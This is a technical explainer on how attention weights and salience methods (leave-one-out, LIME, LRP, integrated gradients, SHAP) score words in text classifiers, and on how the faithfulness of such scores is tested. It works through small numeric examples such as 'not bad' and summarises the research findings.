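| Simple network with equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network with its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network with the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
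| Simple network with adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights worked better than weights the simple network had learned, so they contain information about which words are useful for the task. But this result, like Denil and colleagues' test with Naive Bayes, doesn't show what the LSTM relied on.

The weights could also help because later parts of a network can use the weights themselves as information, as Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) show in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*. Suppose a network puts most of its weight on a comma when a review is positive and on a full stop when it is negative. Later parts of the network could then classify the review by which punctuation mark has the most weight. Bai and colleagues note that learned weights do sometimes highlight commas, full stops and the marker that separates two pieces of text.

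The adversarial weights in the last row come from a stricter version of Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete new network to reproduce the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. The network had to compute its own weights using the same parameters for every text, which limited how far the weights could move. For a review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one word, while the trained network spread it over several.

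The stricter search still succeeded. On film reviews, it found a network with an F1 score of 0.906, as good as the original's. Its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, where the maximum possible difference is about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that this should make people hesitate to look for the one faithful account of a prediction in attention weights. But they think attention can serve as a plausible explanation, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

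They also trained eight LSTMs that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights stayed much the same across models for film sentences but varied a lot for records of patients without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients look less extreme. Two models trained in the same way can therefore produce quite different heatmaps of the same text.

### The case for salience methods

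Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked what the heatmaps were for. They found that most papers in the dispute were implicitly written for a developer who wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. Salience methods are designed to show this, so they saw no good reason to give the developer attention weights instead. They found it ironic that researchers were judging attention by comparing it with gradients instead of just using the gradients.

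They also argue that convenience is no reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. A typical salience score also takes account of the whole path from the word's embedding to the output, while an attention weight describes a single point in the computation.

The score can still be inaccurate, for example when gradients vanish. Bastings and Filippova do not endorse any particular salience method, and they call scores for single tokens an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

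They also discuss the objection that researchers had been testing the wrong task. Translation gets much worse with equal attention weights, whereas text classification hardly suffers from random ones, so findings about classifiers may not apply to translation. But they cite a 2019 finding by Ding and colleagues that, even in translation, salience methods match source and target words better than attention does. They did not object to studying attention to find out what it does inside a model.

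### What the weights multiply

An attention heatmap colours each word according to the weight on the hidden state at that word's position. In a bidirectional LSTM, though, the hidden state at "was" can contain information from every other word in the review. In 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues described each hidden state as covering the whole sentence with a focus on the words nearby.

This could explain how "was" can replace "waste". In Jain and Wallace's classifiers, the class score is a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would produce on their own. Suppose the LSTM has carried the evidence from "waste" into every hidden state, so that each would give a score of −4.6. Any weights that add up to 1 then also give −4.6, or a 1% probability of "positive". The prediction therefore depends on "waste" even if all the weight is on "was".

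Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing because attention agreed much better with gradients in the network that keeps words separate. Serrano and Smith tested the idea by varying how far information could travel. When each hidden state covered only a word and its close neighbours, labels changed after fewer removals than with a recurrent network. With no mixing, far fewer removals were enough, and ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradients, or better. The networks differ in other ways too, but the results fit the explanation well. Some researchers have since changed the training so that each hidden state stays closer to its own word. That may give clearer maps of the new model, but it does not explain a model already trained without the change.

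Attention weights also don't show how large the hidden states are. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08 to the sum, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, so the word with a quarter of the attention contributes five times as much. Direction matters too, because vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out.

### Attention in transformers

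Both problems are greater in transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer computes attention in every layer, so the hidden states become more mixed with each layer. Each layer also has several attention heads that compute separate weights, so a single text produces many grids. Each head multiplies its weights by transformed versions of the hidden states, called value vectors.

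Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct for the size and direction of these vectors. They measure a token's contribution as

attention weight × (length of value vector / length of output) × cosine

The cosine is 1 if the value vector points in the same direction as the layer's output, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. In pictures of the model Llama 3.1 8B, the first token receives a large share of the attention but contributes very little. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a sink with a large value vector can dominate the output at several positions, so it is not safe to ignore all sinks.

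Cunningham and Muça Cirone then removed the highest-scoring tokens from the input of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best, and raw attention did worst. They did not remove sinks, because deleting those does disproportionate damage. Their formula accounts for size and direction, but the value vectors still come from hidden states that mix several tokens, so a contribution weight does not correspond to a single input word either.

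Another approach combines the layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes attention rollout, which averages each layer's attention grid with an identity matrix, where each token maps only to itself, then multiplies the results across layers. This tracks the mixing from layer to layer, but it uses only the attention weights and leaves out the value vectors. Other methods also use gradients. Grad-SAM, for example, sets negative gradients to zero and multiplies the attention weights by the result. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) presents Grad-SAM as an improvement on raw attention, which it describes as needing little compute but not always being faithful.

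Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a way to make attention weights useful without treating them as explanations. To show how heads differ, they gave a model a report on a football game and asked for the kicker Neil Rackers's shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and listed all three of his distances. One head had large weights on those three numbers in the report, while two others had large weights on seemingly unrelated passages. Averaging all heads would mix the useful weights with the useless ones.

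Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learn one coefficient per head. They remove random parts of many example texts, measure how the probability of the model's answer changes, and choose the coefficients that best predict those changes. For a new text, they multiply each head's weights by its coefficient and add up the results. The scores were about as reliable as those from methods that remove parts of every new text many times, and they took much less computation. Their reliability depends on the removals used for training, since a plain average over the same heads was often quite inaccurate.

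*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes the direct use of attention weights as still debated, and some researchers continue to rely on them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as a useful partial explanation, citing Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that an explanation need not be the only one. To support this, it removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the predictions change.

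## Scores from removing words and from dividing up the prediction, 2016 to 2017

In 2016 and 2017, researchers proposed salience scores that don't rely on a single gradient or on attention weights. Some methods run the model on copies of the text with words removed. Others divide the class score among the words, usually by comparing the text with a baseline, a reference input meant to contain no information. Different methods can give the same word opposite colours, even in a two-word review.

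Let n be 1 if the review contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for "bad". Suppose a network computes the class score for "positive" as

f = −0.5n − 2b + 3nb

The last term counts only when both words are present. There are four possible texts:

| Text | Class score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +0.5 |

The words "not" and "bad" are each negative on their own, but "not bad" is a mildly positive review, with a score of +0.5. A heatmap has to account for that score with one number for each word.

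### Leaving out one word

The most direct method is leave-one-out. It removes one word, runs the model again and records the change:

score of a word = f(text) − f(text without the word)

Without "not", the class score falls from +0.5 to −2, so "not" scores +2.5. Without "bad", it falls to −0.5, so "bad" scores +1.0. Both words are red on the map. The two scores add up to 3.5 instead of +0.5, because both include the 3 points for the combination. Gradient times input gives the same two scores here, if the formula for f also holds for values of n and b between 0 and 1. Scoring a 100-token text by removal takes 101 runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each removed token.

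*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* popularised the method for text with a slightly different formula. It measures the loss for the correct label, −ln(p), and divides the change by the original loss:

score of a word = (loss without the word − loss) / loss

The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, but the paper's results fit the order used here. For "not bad", with "positive" as the correct label, "not" scores about 3.5 and "bad" about 1.1.

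Dividing by the loss produces very large scores when the model was almost certain. A word whose removal lowers the probability from 99% to 90% scores 9.5, while one whose removal lowers it from 60% to 30% scores 1.4. This makes scores harder to compare between models. "Masterpiece" had an average score of 104 in a bidirectional LSTM and 3.3 in a simple recurrent network. The paper attributes the difference to the LSTM's gates, but part of it could come from the LSTM making more confident predictions.

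Negative scores, which mark words whose removal improves the prediction, were useful for finding errors. In the very positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", removing "bonehead" reduced the loss by 82%. The words "shame" in a plot description and "enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this" also had strongly negative scores.

Leave-one-out gives both "superb" and "wonderful" a score of zero if either word alone is enough for the prediction. The erasure paper therefore also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. A review of 120 words, the average length in its hotel data, has more than 10³⁵ possible sets, so the paper trained a second model to choose the words and rewarded it more for changing the label with fewer removals. This method produces a set of words but no score for each word.

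Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) criticised leave-one-out for a different reason in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*. The method gave "terribly" a negative score in "talented and terribly charismatic", although the phrase is praise. They then put "terribly" before words such as "awesome" in 66 positive examples and ranked each example's words from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68.

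They regard this as a failure of the scores and attribute it to the model's confidence. Networks can be highly confident even about meaningless text, so a change in confidence may be a poor guide to a word's importance. But leave-one-out measured the effect of removing "terribly" from the phrase, and the model did become more confident without it, so the map may correctly describe a model that misreads "terribly charismatic". Wallace and colleagues got more sensible maps by replacing confidence with the share of similar training examples that have the predicted label, but those maps explain that share instead of the model's confidence.

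### Fitting a linear model to many removals

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removed many words at once. Their method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Make a large number of copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the label.
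3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Choose a small number of words and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which of these words are present.

The linear model is g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where each z is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimizes the weighted sum of the squared errors, (f − g)², and the slopes w₁, w₂ and so on become the salience scores. They describe the simple word-count model that behaves most like the network on texts similar to this one.

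LIME needs no gradients, so it works with any classifier. It takes longer with more copies, because the classifier has to run on each one. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a fast classifier in under three seconds on a laptop, but a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

One LIME map exposed a serious problem in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right 94% of the time on held-out posts, but the map highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. A count of the training data confirmed the problem. "Posting", which comes from the message headers, occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

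"Not bad" has only four possible copies, so it is easy to fit the linear model by hand. If all four have equal weight, the best fit is

g = −0.75 + 1.0n − 0.5b

| Text | Network | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | −0.75 |
| "not" | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| "bad" | −2 | −1.25 |
| "not bad" | +0.5 | −0.25 |

"Not" now scores +1.0 and "bad" scores −0.5, so "bad" has turned blue. The fit is off by 0.75 on every text and classifies "not bad", the text it should explain, as negative.

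LIME would not weight the copies equally. Suppose it gives the full text a weight of 1, each one-word copy 0.5, and the empty copy 0.1. The slopes are then +1.9 for "not" and +0.4 for "bad", the fit predicts +0.3 for "not bad", and "bad" is red again. If the empty copy's weight shrinks to zero, the slopes become the leave-one-out scores, +2.5 and +1.0. The colour of "bad" therefore depends on a setting that the designer or user chooses.

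Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the user the result. For "not bad" with equal weights, this would reveal a problem that the user couldn't see from the coloured words alone.

LIME works as intended when the classifier is itself linear. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) examined classifiers that multiply each word's TF-IDF value by a learned coefficient. TF-IDF is a word count adjusted so that words found in many documents count for less. LIME's scores were proportional to the words' true contributions. For one restaurant-site review with 35 distinct words, the scores were about 1.36 times as large as those contributions.

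The copies are random, so the scores can vary from run to run. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty from sampling. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) explains that the usual version of LIME for text removes all occurrences of a word together. If a review contains both "not bad" and "bad acting", both occurrences of "bad" get the same score and colour.

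### Texts that nobody would write

Removing "hate" from "I hate the movie" leaves "I the movie". A network trained on ordinary reviews has seen few texts like this, so its output may change because the sentence is ungrammatical rather than because evidence is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same problem for images with altered pixels, where the class score might drop only because the network never saw anything similar in training. They were less worried about linear models, where removing one input cannot affect how the model treats the rest.

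There are several ways to "remove" a word, and none avoids the problem. Deleting it shifts all later words by one position. Replacing it with the token for unknown words, as LIME for text commonly does, keeps the positions, but the new token may itself affect the score. Setting its embedding to zero gives the network an input that corresponds to no word.

Even when removing a word leaves a grammatical sentence, that sentence can be a strange comparison for the original. Removing "not" from "The film is not bad" gives "The film is bad", which has the opposite meaning rather than less information.

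The problem grows with the number of missing words. Leave-one-out removes only one word at a time. LIME's copies may lack most of the text, although the weights limit their influence. Sun and colleagues reproduce an example that shows how removing words that seem unimportant can change another word's score. The least important word is removed repeatedly from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?". The word "advertisement" has the highest leave-one-out score at the first two steps but the lowest at the third.

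### Passing the class score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores words without altering the text. Bach and colleagues published it for pictures in 2015, and Arras, Horn and colleagues adapted it to a text classifier in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016).

The method first runs the network and takes the class score as the total amount of "relevance". It then divides this amount among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the embeddings. If unit j has the value x and its connection to unit k has the weight w, its contribution z to unit k is xw plus an equal share of any constant that unit k adds. Unit j then receives

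relevance from k = (z / sum of all contributions to k) × relevance of k

A small constant keeps the division from producing huge numbers when the contributions nearly cancel. Where the network keeps only the largest of several values, that value receives all the relevance. A word's score is the sum of the relevance of the numbers in its embedding. Total relevance stays the same in every layer, so the word scores add up to the class score. The calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

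A network could compute the example with a hidden unit h = ReLU(n + b − 1), which is 1 only when both words are present, and the class score −0.5n − 2b + 3h. For "not bad", the score of +0.5 is the sum of −0.5 from "not", −2 from "bad" and +3 from the hidden unit. The two words contribute equally to the hidden unit, so each receives 1.5 of its 3 points. "Not" therefore scores −0.5 + 1.5 = +1.0, and "bad" scores −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. The equal split comes from LRP's rule and this network's design, and LRP can give the words different scores in a network that computes the same f differently.

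Arras and colleagues tested their scores by deleting up to 50 words from each of 4,963 newsgroup posts. In posts the network had classified correctly, accuracy fell fastest when they deleted the words with the highest LRP scores first. Deleting words in order of squared gradient had less effect. In misclassified posts, deleting the words with the most negative LRP scores for the correct topic raised accuracy the most. Squared gradients are never negative, so they cannot identify such words.

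This is good evidence that LRP found influential words, but the comparison may favour LRP. Arras and colleagues deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that LRP is equivalent to a method that compares every unit with zero. The test and LRP therefore both use zero to represent a missing word.

### A neural network against a word-count classifier

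Arras and colleagues also used LRP to compare two models that sorted posts into 20 topics. One was a convolutional network, which applies 800 detectors to pairs of neighbouring words and keeps each detector's strongest response. The other was a support vector machine, a linear classifier that multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a learned weight. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 80.19% for the network and 80.10% for the support vector machine.

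On a post about space, the network's heatmap highlighted a few words related to the topic. The word-count classifier's heatmap also had strong colours on "the", "is" and "of". When that heatmap showed evidence for medicine, "sickness" and "distress" counted against medicine. Across all posts, the words with the highest scores for space included the names "pat" and "henry". "Henry" occurred 201 times in the training data, 79.1% of them in posts about space. "Weightlessness" was missing from the training data, so the word-count classifier had to ignore it, but the network gave it relevance because its embedding resembled those of words in the training data.

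Arras and colleagues concluded that the network was easier to explain than the word-count classifier, and supported this with a measure they called explanatory power. They used the LRP scores to summarize each post, then tried to identify its topic from posts with similar summaries. This gave the correct topic 80.76% of the time with the network's summaries and 79.78% with the classifier's. The difference was significant at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%.

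The network's result also relied on more detail than a heatmap contains, because its summaries used a separate score for each of the 300 numbers in a word's embedding. With one score per word, as in a heatmap, the network reached only 78.47%, which is below the word-count classifier.

The word-count classifier's map is less attractive but not a worse explanation, because it shows the classifier's whole calculation, as the table for "Great film, but dull" did. If "henry" has a strong colour, the classifier uses the name as evidence. The network's map is more plausible, but it only summarises a more complicated calculation.

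### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, computes the gradient at many points on the way and averages it. For each number x in the input, with the baseline value x′, the score is

(x − x′) × average gradient for x along the line

Adding up the scores for all the numbers in an embedding gives the word's score.

For "not bad", the baseline is the empty text, and both words rise together from strength 0 to strength 1. At strength a, the gradient for "not" is −0.5 + 3a, which rises from −0.5 to +2.5 and averages +1.0. The gradient for "bad" is −2 + 3a, which rises from −2 to +1 and averages −0.5. "Bad" counts against the review for the first two thirds of the path and in its favour after that.

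The two scores add up to +0.5, exactly the difference between the class scores of "not bad" and the empty text. This property is completeness:

sum of all scores = prediction for the text − prediction for the baseline

Completeness also helps check the calculation, which is approximate because a computer can only average over a limited number of points. With the usual formula and ten points, the example gives +1.15 and −0.35, which add up to 0.80 instead of 0.50. With 100 points, the sum is 0.53. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Each point requires a run of the model and a backward pass.

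Complete scores are not necessarily good. For example, giving "not" the whole +0.5 and "bad" nothing would also be complete. Researchers later proved limits on what users can learn from complete methods.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their choice of a straight line with further requirements, including that two inputs with identical roles and values should have identical scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients meets such requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give new sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meets. These results help justify the method's formula but don't settle which baseline to use.

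Integrated gradients can reveal odd behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The method gave high scores to sensible phrases such as "how many", which signals a numeric answer, but also to the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### Averaging over every order

Lundberg and Lee based their method, SHAP, on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The words join the text one at a time, and each receives the change in the prediction that occurs when it joins. Since the result depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders:

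| Order | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" joins first | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| "bad" joins first | +2.5 | −2.0 |
| Average | +1.0 | −0.5 |

Many orders lead to the same comparison, so the formula groups them by the set S of words that are already present. For a text of M words, the score of word i is

the sum over all sets S without i of |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before i. With two words, both fractions are 1/2.

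Lundberg and Lee prove that only these scores meet three requirements. The scores must add up to the prediction minus the prediction with every word missing, which is completeness again. A missing word must score zero. If a change to the model raises a word's effect or leaves it the same, whatever other words are present, that word's score must not fall. The proof applies once the designer has decided what "missing" means.

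Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a prediction for every subset of the words, which means about a million runs for 20 words and about 10³⁰ for 100. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes alternatives such as sampling some of the subsets and using shortcuts designed for particular kinds of model.

Another alternative, Kernel SHAP, is a version of LIME's linear fit. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's weights heuristic and show which weights produce Shapley values. Those weights are infinite for the full and empty texts, so the linear model must match the network exactly on both. For "not bad", the fit becomes g = 1.0n − 0.5b, which is off by 1.5 for "not" alone and for "bad" alone.

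Shapley values and integrated gradients both handle repeated evidence better than leave-one-out. If either "superb" or "wonderful" alone would raise a score from 0 to 1, and both are present, each word receives 0.5. The two methods can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, in this case 1 and 3. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input 0.5. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

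### What stands for an empty text

In the example, the empty text has a class score of zero, so the baseline is easy to overlook. In a real network, every complete method divides up the difference between the class score and its value at some baseline, and changing the baseline changes the word scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for pictures. For text, they used embeddings of all zeros. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding of all zeros represents a word with no importance. They also advise checking that the prediction for the baseline is close to zero, because the scores then divide up the prediction itself.

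Others doubted that zero is neutral for words. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in an integrated gradients map for a question-answering model and suspected that the zero baseline was the cause. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out that a zero embedding, or that of the padding token used to fill up short texts, could lie close to the embedding of a real word. If the baseline matched the embedding of "bad" in the example, "bad" would not change along the path, so it would score zero and "not" would score +2.5.

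Another candidate is the mask token, which marks hidden words when models such as BERT are trained to fill them in. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a model's output for texts containing only mask tokens or only padding tokens. With 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for mask tokens and 1.12 for padding tokens, so the mask was much closer to neutral. With a single token, the outputs were nearly equal, at 1.36 for the mask and 1.40 for padding.

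*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists another baseline option, the average of all the embeddings in the model. It also describes the baseline used in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, which masks one word at a time and leaves the others in place. Because only one word changes, completeness means that its total score equals its leave-one-out score with the mask as the replacement. For "not bad", this would again give scores of +2.5 and +1.0.

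Masks don't work as a baseline for every language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline for a diffusion model, which learns to predict masked tokens at every position. The paper notes that models trained to write one token at a time have never learned to treat any token, or a zero embedding, as missing information.

Integrated gradients also has settings other than the baseline. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) compares eight versions of the method, which differ in the baseline (two options), the number of steps (100 or 1,000), and the quantity being explained (the probability or the class score). A caption with only the words "integrated gradients" doesn't specify any of these settings.

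### Why "bad" changes colour

These are the scores for "not bad", with the cost of each method for a text of 100 tokens:

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum | Cost for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +2.5 | +1.0 | +3.5 | 101 runs |
| Gradient times input | +2.5 | +1.0 | +3.5 | 1 run and 1 backward pass |
| Linear fit with equal weights | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | often 5,000 runs |
| LRP, for the network above | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 run and 1 backward pass |
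| Integrated gradients | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | usually 20 to 300 runs and backward passes |
| Shapley values | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | about 10³⁰ runs if exact |

These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how deleting a word from this text changes the class score. Deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the score, so "bad" is red. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up the difference in score between the text and an empty one. The share given to "bad" partly reflects its effect when "not" is absent or only partly present. That effect is strongly negative, so "bad" is blue.

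Readers can easily misread either map. Removing "bad" would lower the review's score from +0.5 to −0.5, but a reader who sees the word in blue might think the review would be more positive without it. The word alone scores −2, but a reader who sees it in red might think the network treats it as praise.

Neither map shows the 3 points that the words contribute only together. A network with the class score 1.0n − 0.5b has no such interaction, yet its integrated gradients and Shapley maps for "not bad" are identical to those of the original network. "Not" alone scores +1.0 in this network and −0.5 in the original. Leave-one-out has the same problem, since a network with the score −3 + 2.5n + 1.0b would produce the same +2.5 and +1.0.

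### Scores for phrases and pairs

Sundararajan and colleagues write that their method does not address interactions between inputs. A partial remedy is to score a phrase as a unit, and Sun and colleagues note that researchers have extended word removal to whole phrases. Removing the phrase "not bad" lowers the class score from +0.5 to 0, so the phrase scores +0.5. This correctly identifies it as mildly positive, but somebody has to decide which words form a phrase, and the score does not show how those words interact.

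An interaction score measures the joint effect directly:

f(both words) − f(first word only) − f(second word only) + f(neither word)

For "not bad", the interaction is 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 3. This value and the words' separate scores of −0.5 and −2 together describe the network's behaviour on all four texts. In a longer review, the rest of the text stays in place during the four runs, so the interaction between two words can depend on their context.

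Like other scores for pairs, interaction scores have to be shown in a table rather than by colouring words. Scoring pairs may also not be enough. The effect of "not that bad" could depend on all three words, and a text of 100 tokens has 161,700 possible groups of three.

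## Testing whether the highlighted words drove the prediction, from 2018

By 2018 researchers had many ways to score words but few ways to check the scores. A heatmap that highlights "hate" looks right to a reader whether or not the model relied on that word, so the scores have to be checked against the model itself. Most researchers did this by editing the text and looking at how the prediction changed.

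### Removing the words that seem unimportant

If a map is right about which words matter, the model should be able to do without the others. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed those other words and looked at what remained. They called the procedure input reduction:

1. Score each word for the answer that the model gives to the full text.
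2. Remove the word with the lowest score and run the model again.
3. If the answer is still the same, score the remaining words and repeat.
4. Stop when the next removal would change the answer.

The scores came from gradient times input, a fast substitute for leaving out each word in turn (leave-one-out). Both methods led to the same words being removed.

One of their models answered questions about a passage by picking out a piece of it. The questions came from a dataset called SQuAD. In one passage, the Panthers practise at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University before the Super Bowl. Feng and colleagues shortened only the question. The model gives one probability for where the answer starts and one for where it ends:

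| Question | Start | End | Word removed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 90% | 89% | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 92% | 88% | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 91% | 88% | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 92% | 89% | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 94% | 90% | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 93% | 90% | Where |
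| did practice Super? | 40% | 50% | |

The model's answer is "Stanford University" in every row, and its confidence hardly changes. But after the first removal nobody could answer the question, because the passage names a practice ground for each team.

Feng and colleagues correctly blame the model, not the scores, for "Broncos" ranking last. The model gave the same answer without the name, so the low score describes its behavior accurately. A map with "Broncos" in dark red would have looked better but misled its reader.

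They then looked for the shortest possible texts by also trying to remove other low-scoring words, up to five at each step. The SQuAD questions shrank to an average of 2.27 words. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 78% to 91%. In SNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.50 words. Questions about pictures in the VQA dataset shrank to 2.30 words.

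To find out whether the remaining words contained enough information, Feng and colleagues gave 200 examples per task to crowd workers. The model had answered all of them correctly, in full and reduced form. The people did much worse on the reduced texts:

| Task | People, full text | People, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, "implies" | 76.40% | 27.66% |
| SNLI, "neither" | 55.40% | 52.66% |
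| SNLI, "contradicts" | 76.20% | 60.60% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% |

Guessing among three labels would give 33%, so 27.66% is no better than chance. The small drop for "neither" may only mean that people choose this label when they can't tell. In another experiment, workers chose between the reduced text and a version of the same length made by removing random words. They preferred the reduced text between 42% and 62% of the time, depending on the task and label, so the remaining words did not look especially important to them.

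### Overconfidence and shifting maps

Feng and colleagues' main explanation is overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the correct label a high probability on complete texts, but doesn't teach it to become unsure when evidence is missing. Versions of the SQuAD model from earlier in training behaved much the same way, so longer training was not the cause.

Patterns left by the people who wrote SNLI's sentences could also explain some of the examples, because a model can use these patterns to guess the label without reading the first sentence. Wallace and colleagues found that "nobody" had the highest score every time it appeared in a contradiction. A model that has learned such a pattern needs only one word to make its prediction. Feng and colleagues also gave reduced SNLI sentences to a model with a different design, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. The models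 could agree because both were overconfident or because both had learned the same pattern from the same data. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the patterns but still consider poor estimates of uncertainty the main cause.

Their heatmap for the QuickBooks question, on which "advertisement" falls from the highest leave-one-out score to the lowest, shows a second problem. The fall comes with the removal of "QuickBooks", which leaves the answer unchanged. How can a word that hardly matters change the rest of the map so much? Let q be 1 if "QuickBooks" is present and 0 if not, let a do the same for "advertisement", and suppose the score for the answer is

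f = 2 − 2q + 2qa

With both words, the score is 2. Removing "QuickBooks" leaves it at 2, so that word gets zero. Removing "advertisement" instead lowers it to 0, so that word gets 2. But once "QuickBooks" is gone, the score is 2 with or without "advertisement", so "advertisement" now gets zero too. Each map is correct for its own text, but neither shows that deleting a white word would change the other colours.

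Feng and colleagues tried to repair the models. They continued training on ordinary examples and alternated these with reduced ones, for which they rewarded the model for being unsure. The training maximises

sum of ln p(correct label) over full texts + λ × sum of H over reduced texts

where H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy, which is largest when all labels have the same probability, and λ sets the weight of the second part. Accuracy on full texts stayed within about 0.6 points of its old value. The average reduced question grew from 2.27 words to 4.97 on SQuAD and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA, while reduced SNLI sentences grew from 1.50 to 2.20. The question about Tesla now stopped at "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 52%. Additional training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect.

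People's F1 on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, but for the SNLI label "implies" they reached only 32.37%, which is still chance. The remedy also produces a different model, so it can help someone who is still building a system but not someone who has to explain a decision the old model has already made.

### Deleting the highlighted words

The more common test deletes the words that a map highlights. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets, helped to standardise it. Human annotators had marked the passages that support each label, so researchers could compare a map with people's choices. That comparison measures plausibility. For faithfulness, the benchmark uses two differences, where p is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text:

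comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Suppose a model gives a review a 90% probability of being positive, and a map highlights two words. Removing those words lowers the probability to 40%, so comprehensiveness is 50 points. Keeping only those words gives 85%, so sufficiency is 5 points. A good map should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means the words are sufficient.

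A map can score well on one metric and badly on the other. If a review contains "superb" and "wonderful" and either word is enough for the prediction, a map that highlights only "superb" has perfect sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of zero. The benchmark's creators thought their metrics were reasonable but that how to measure faithfulness needed more research.

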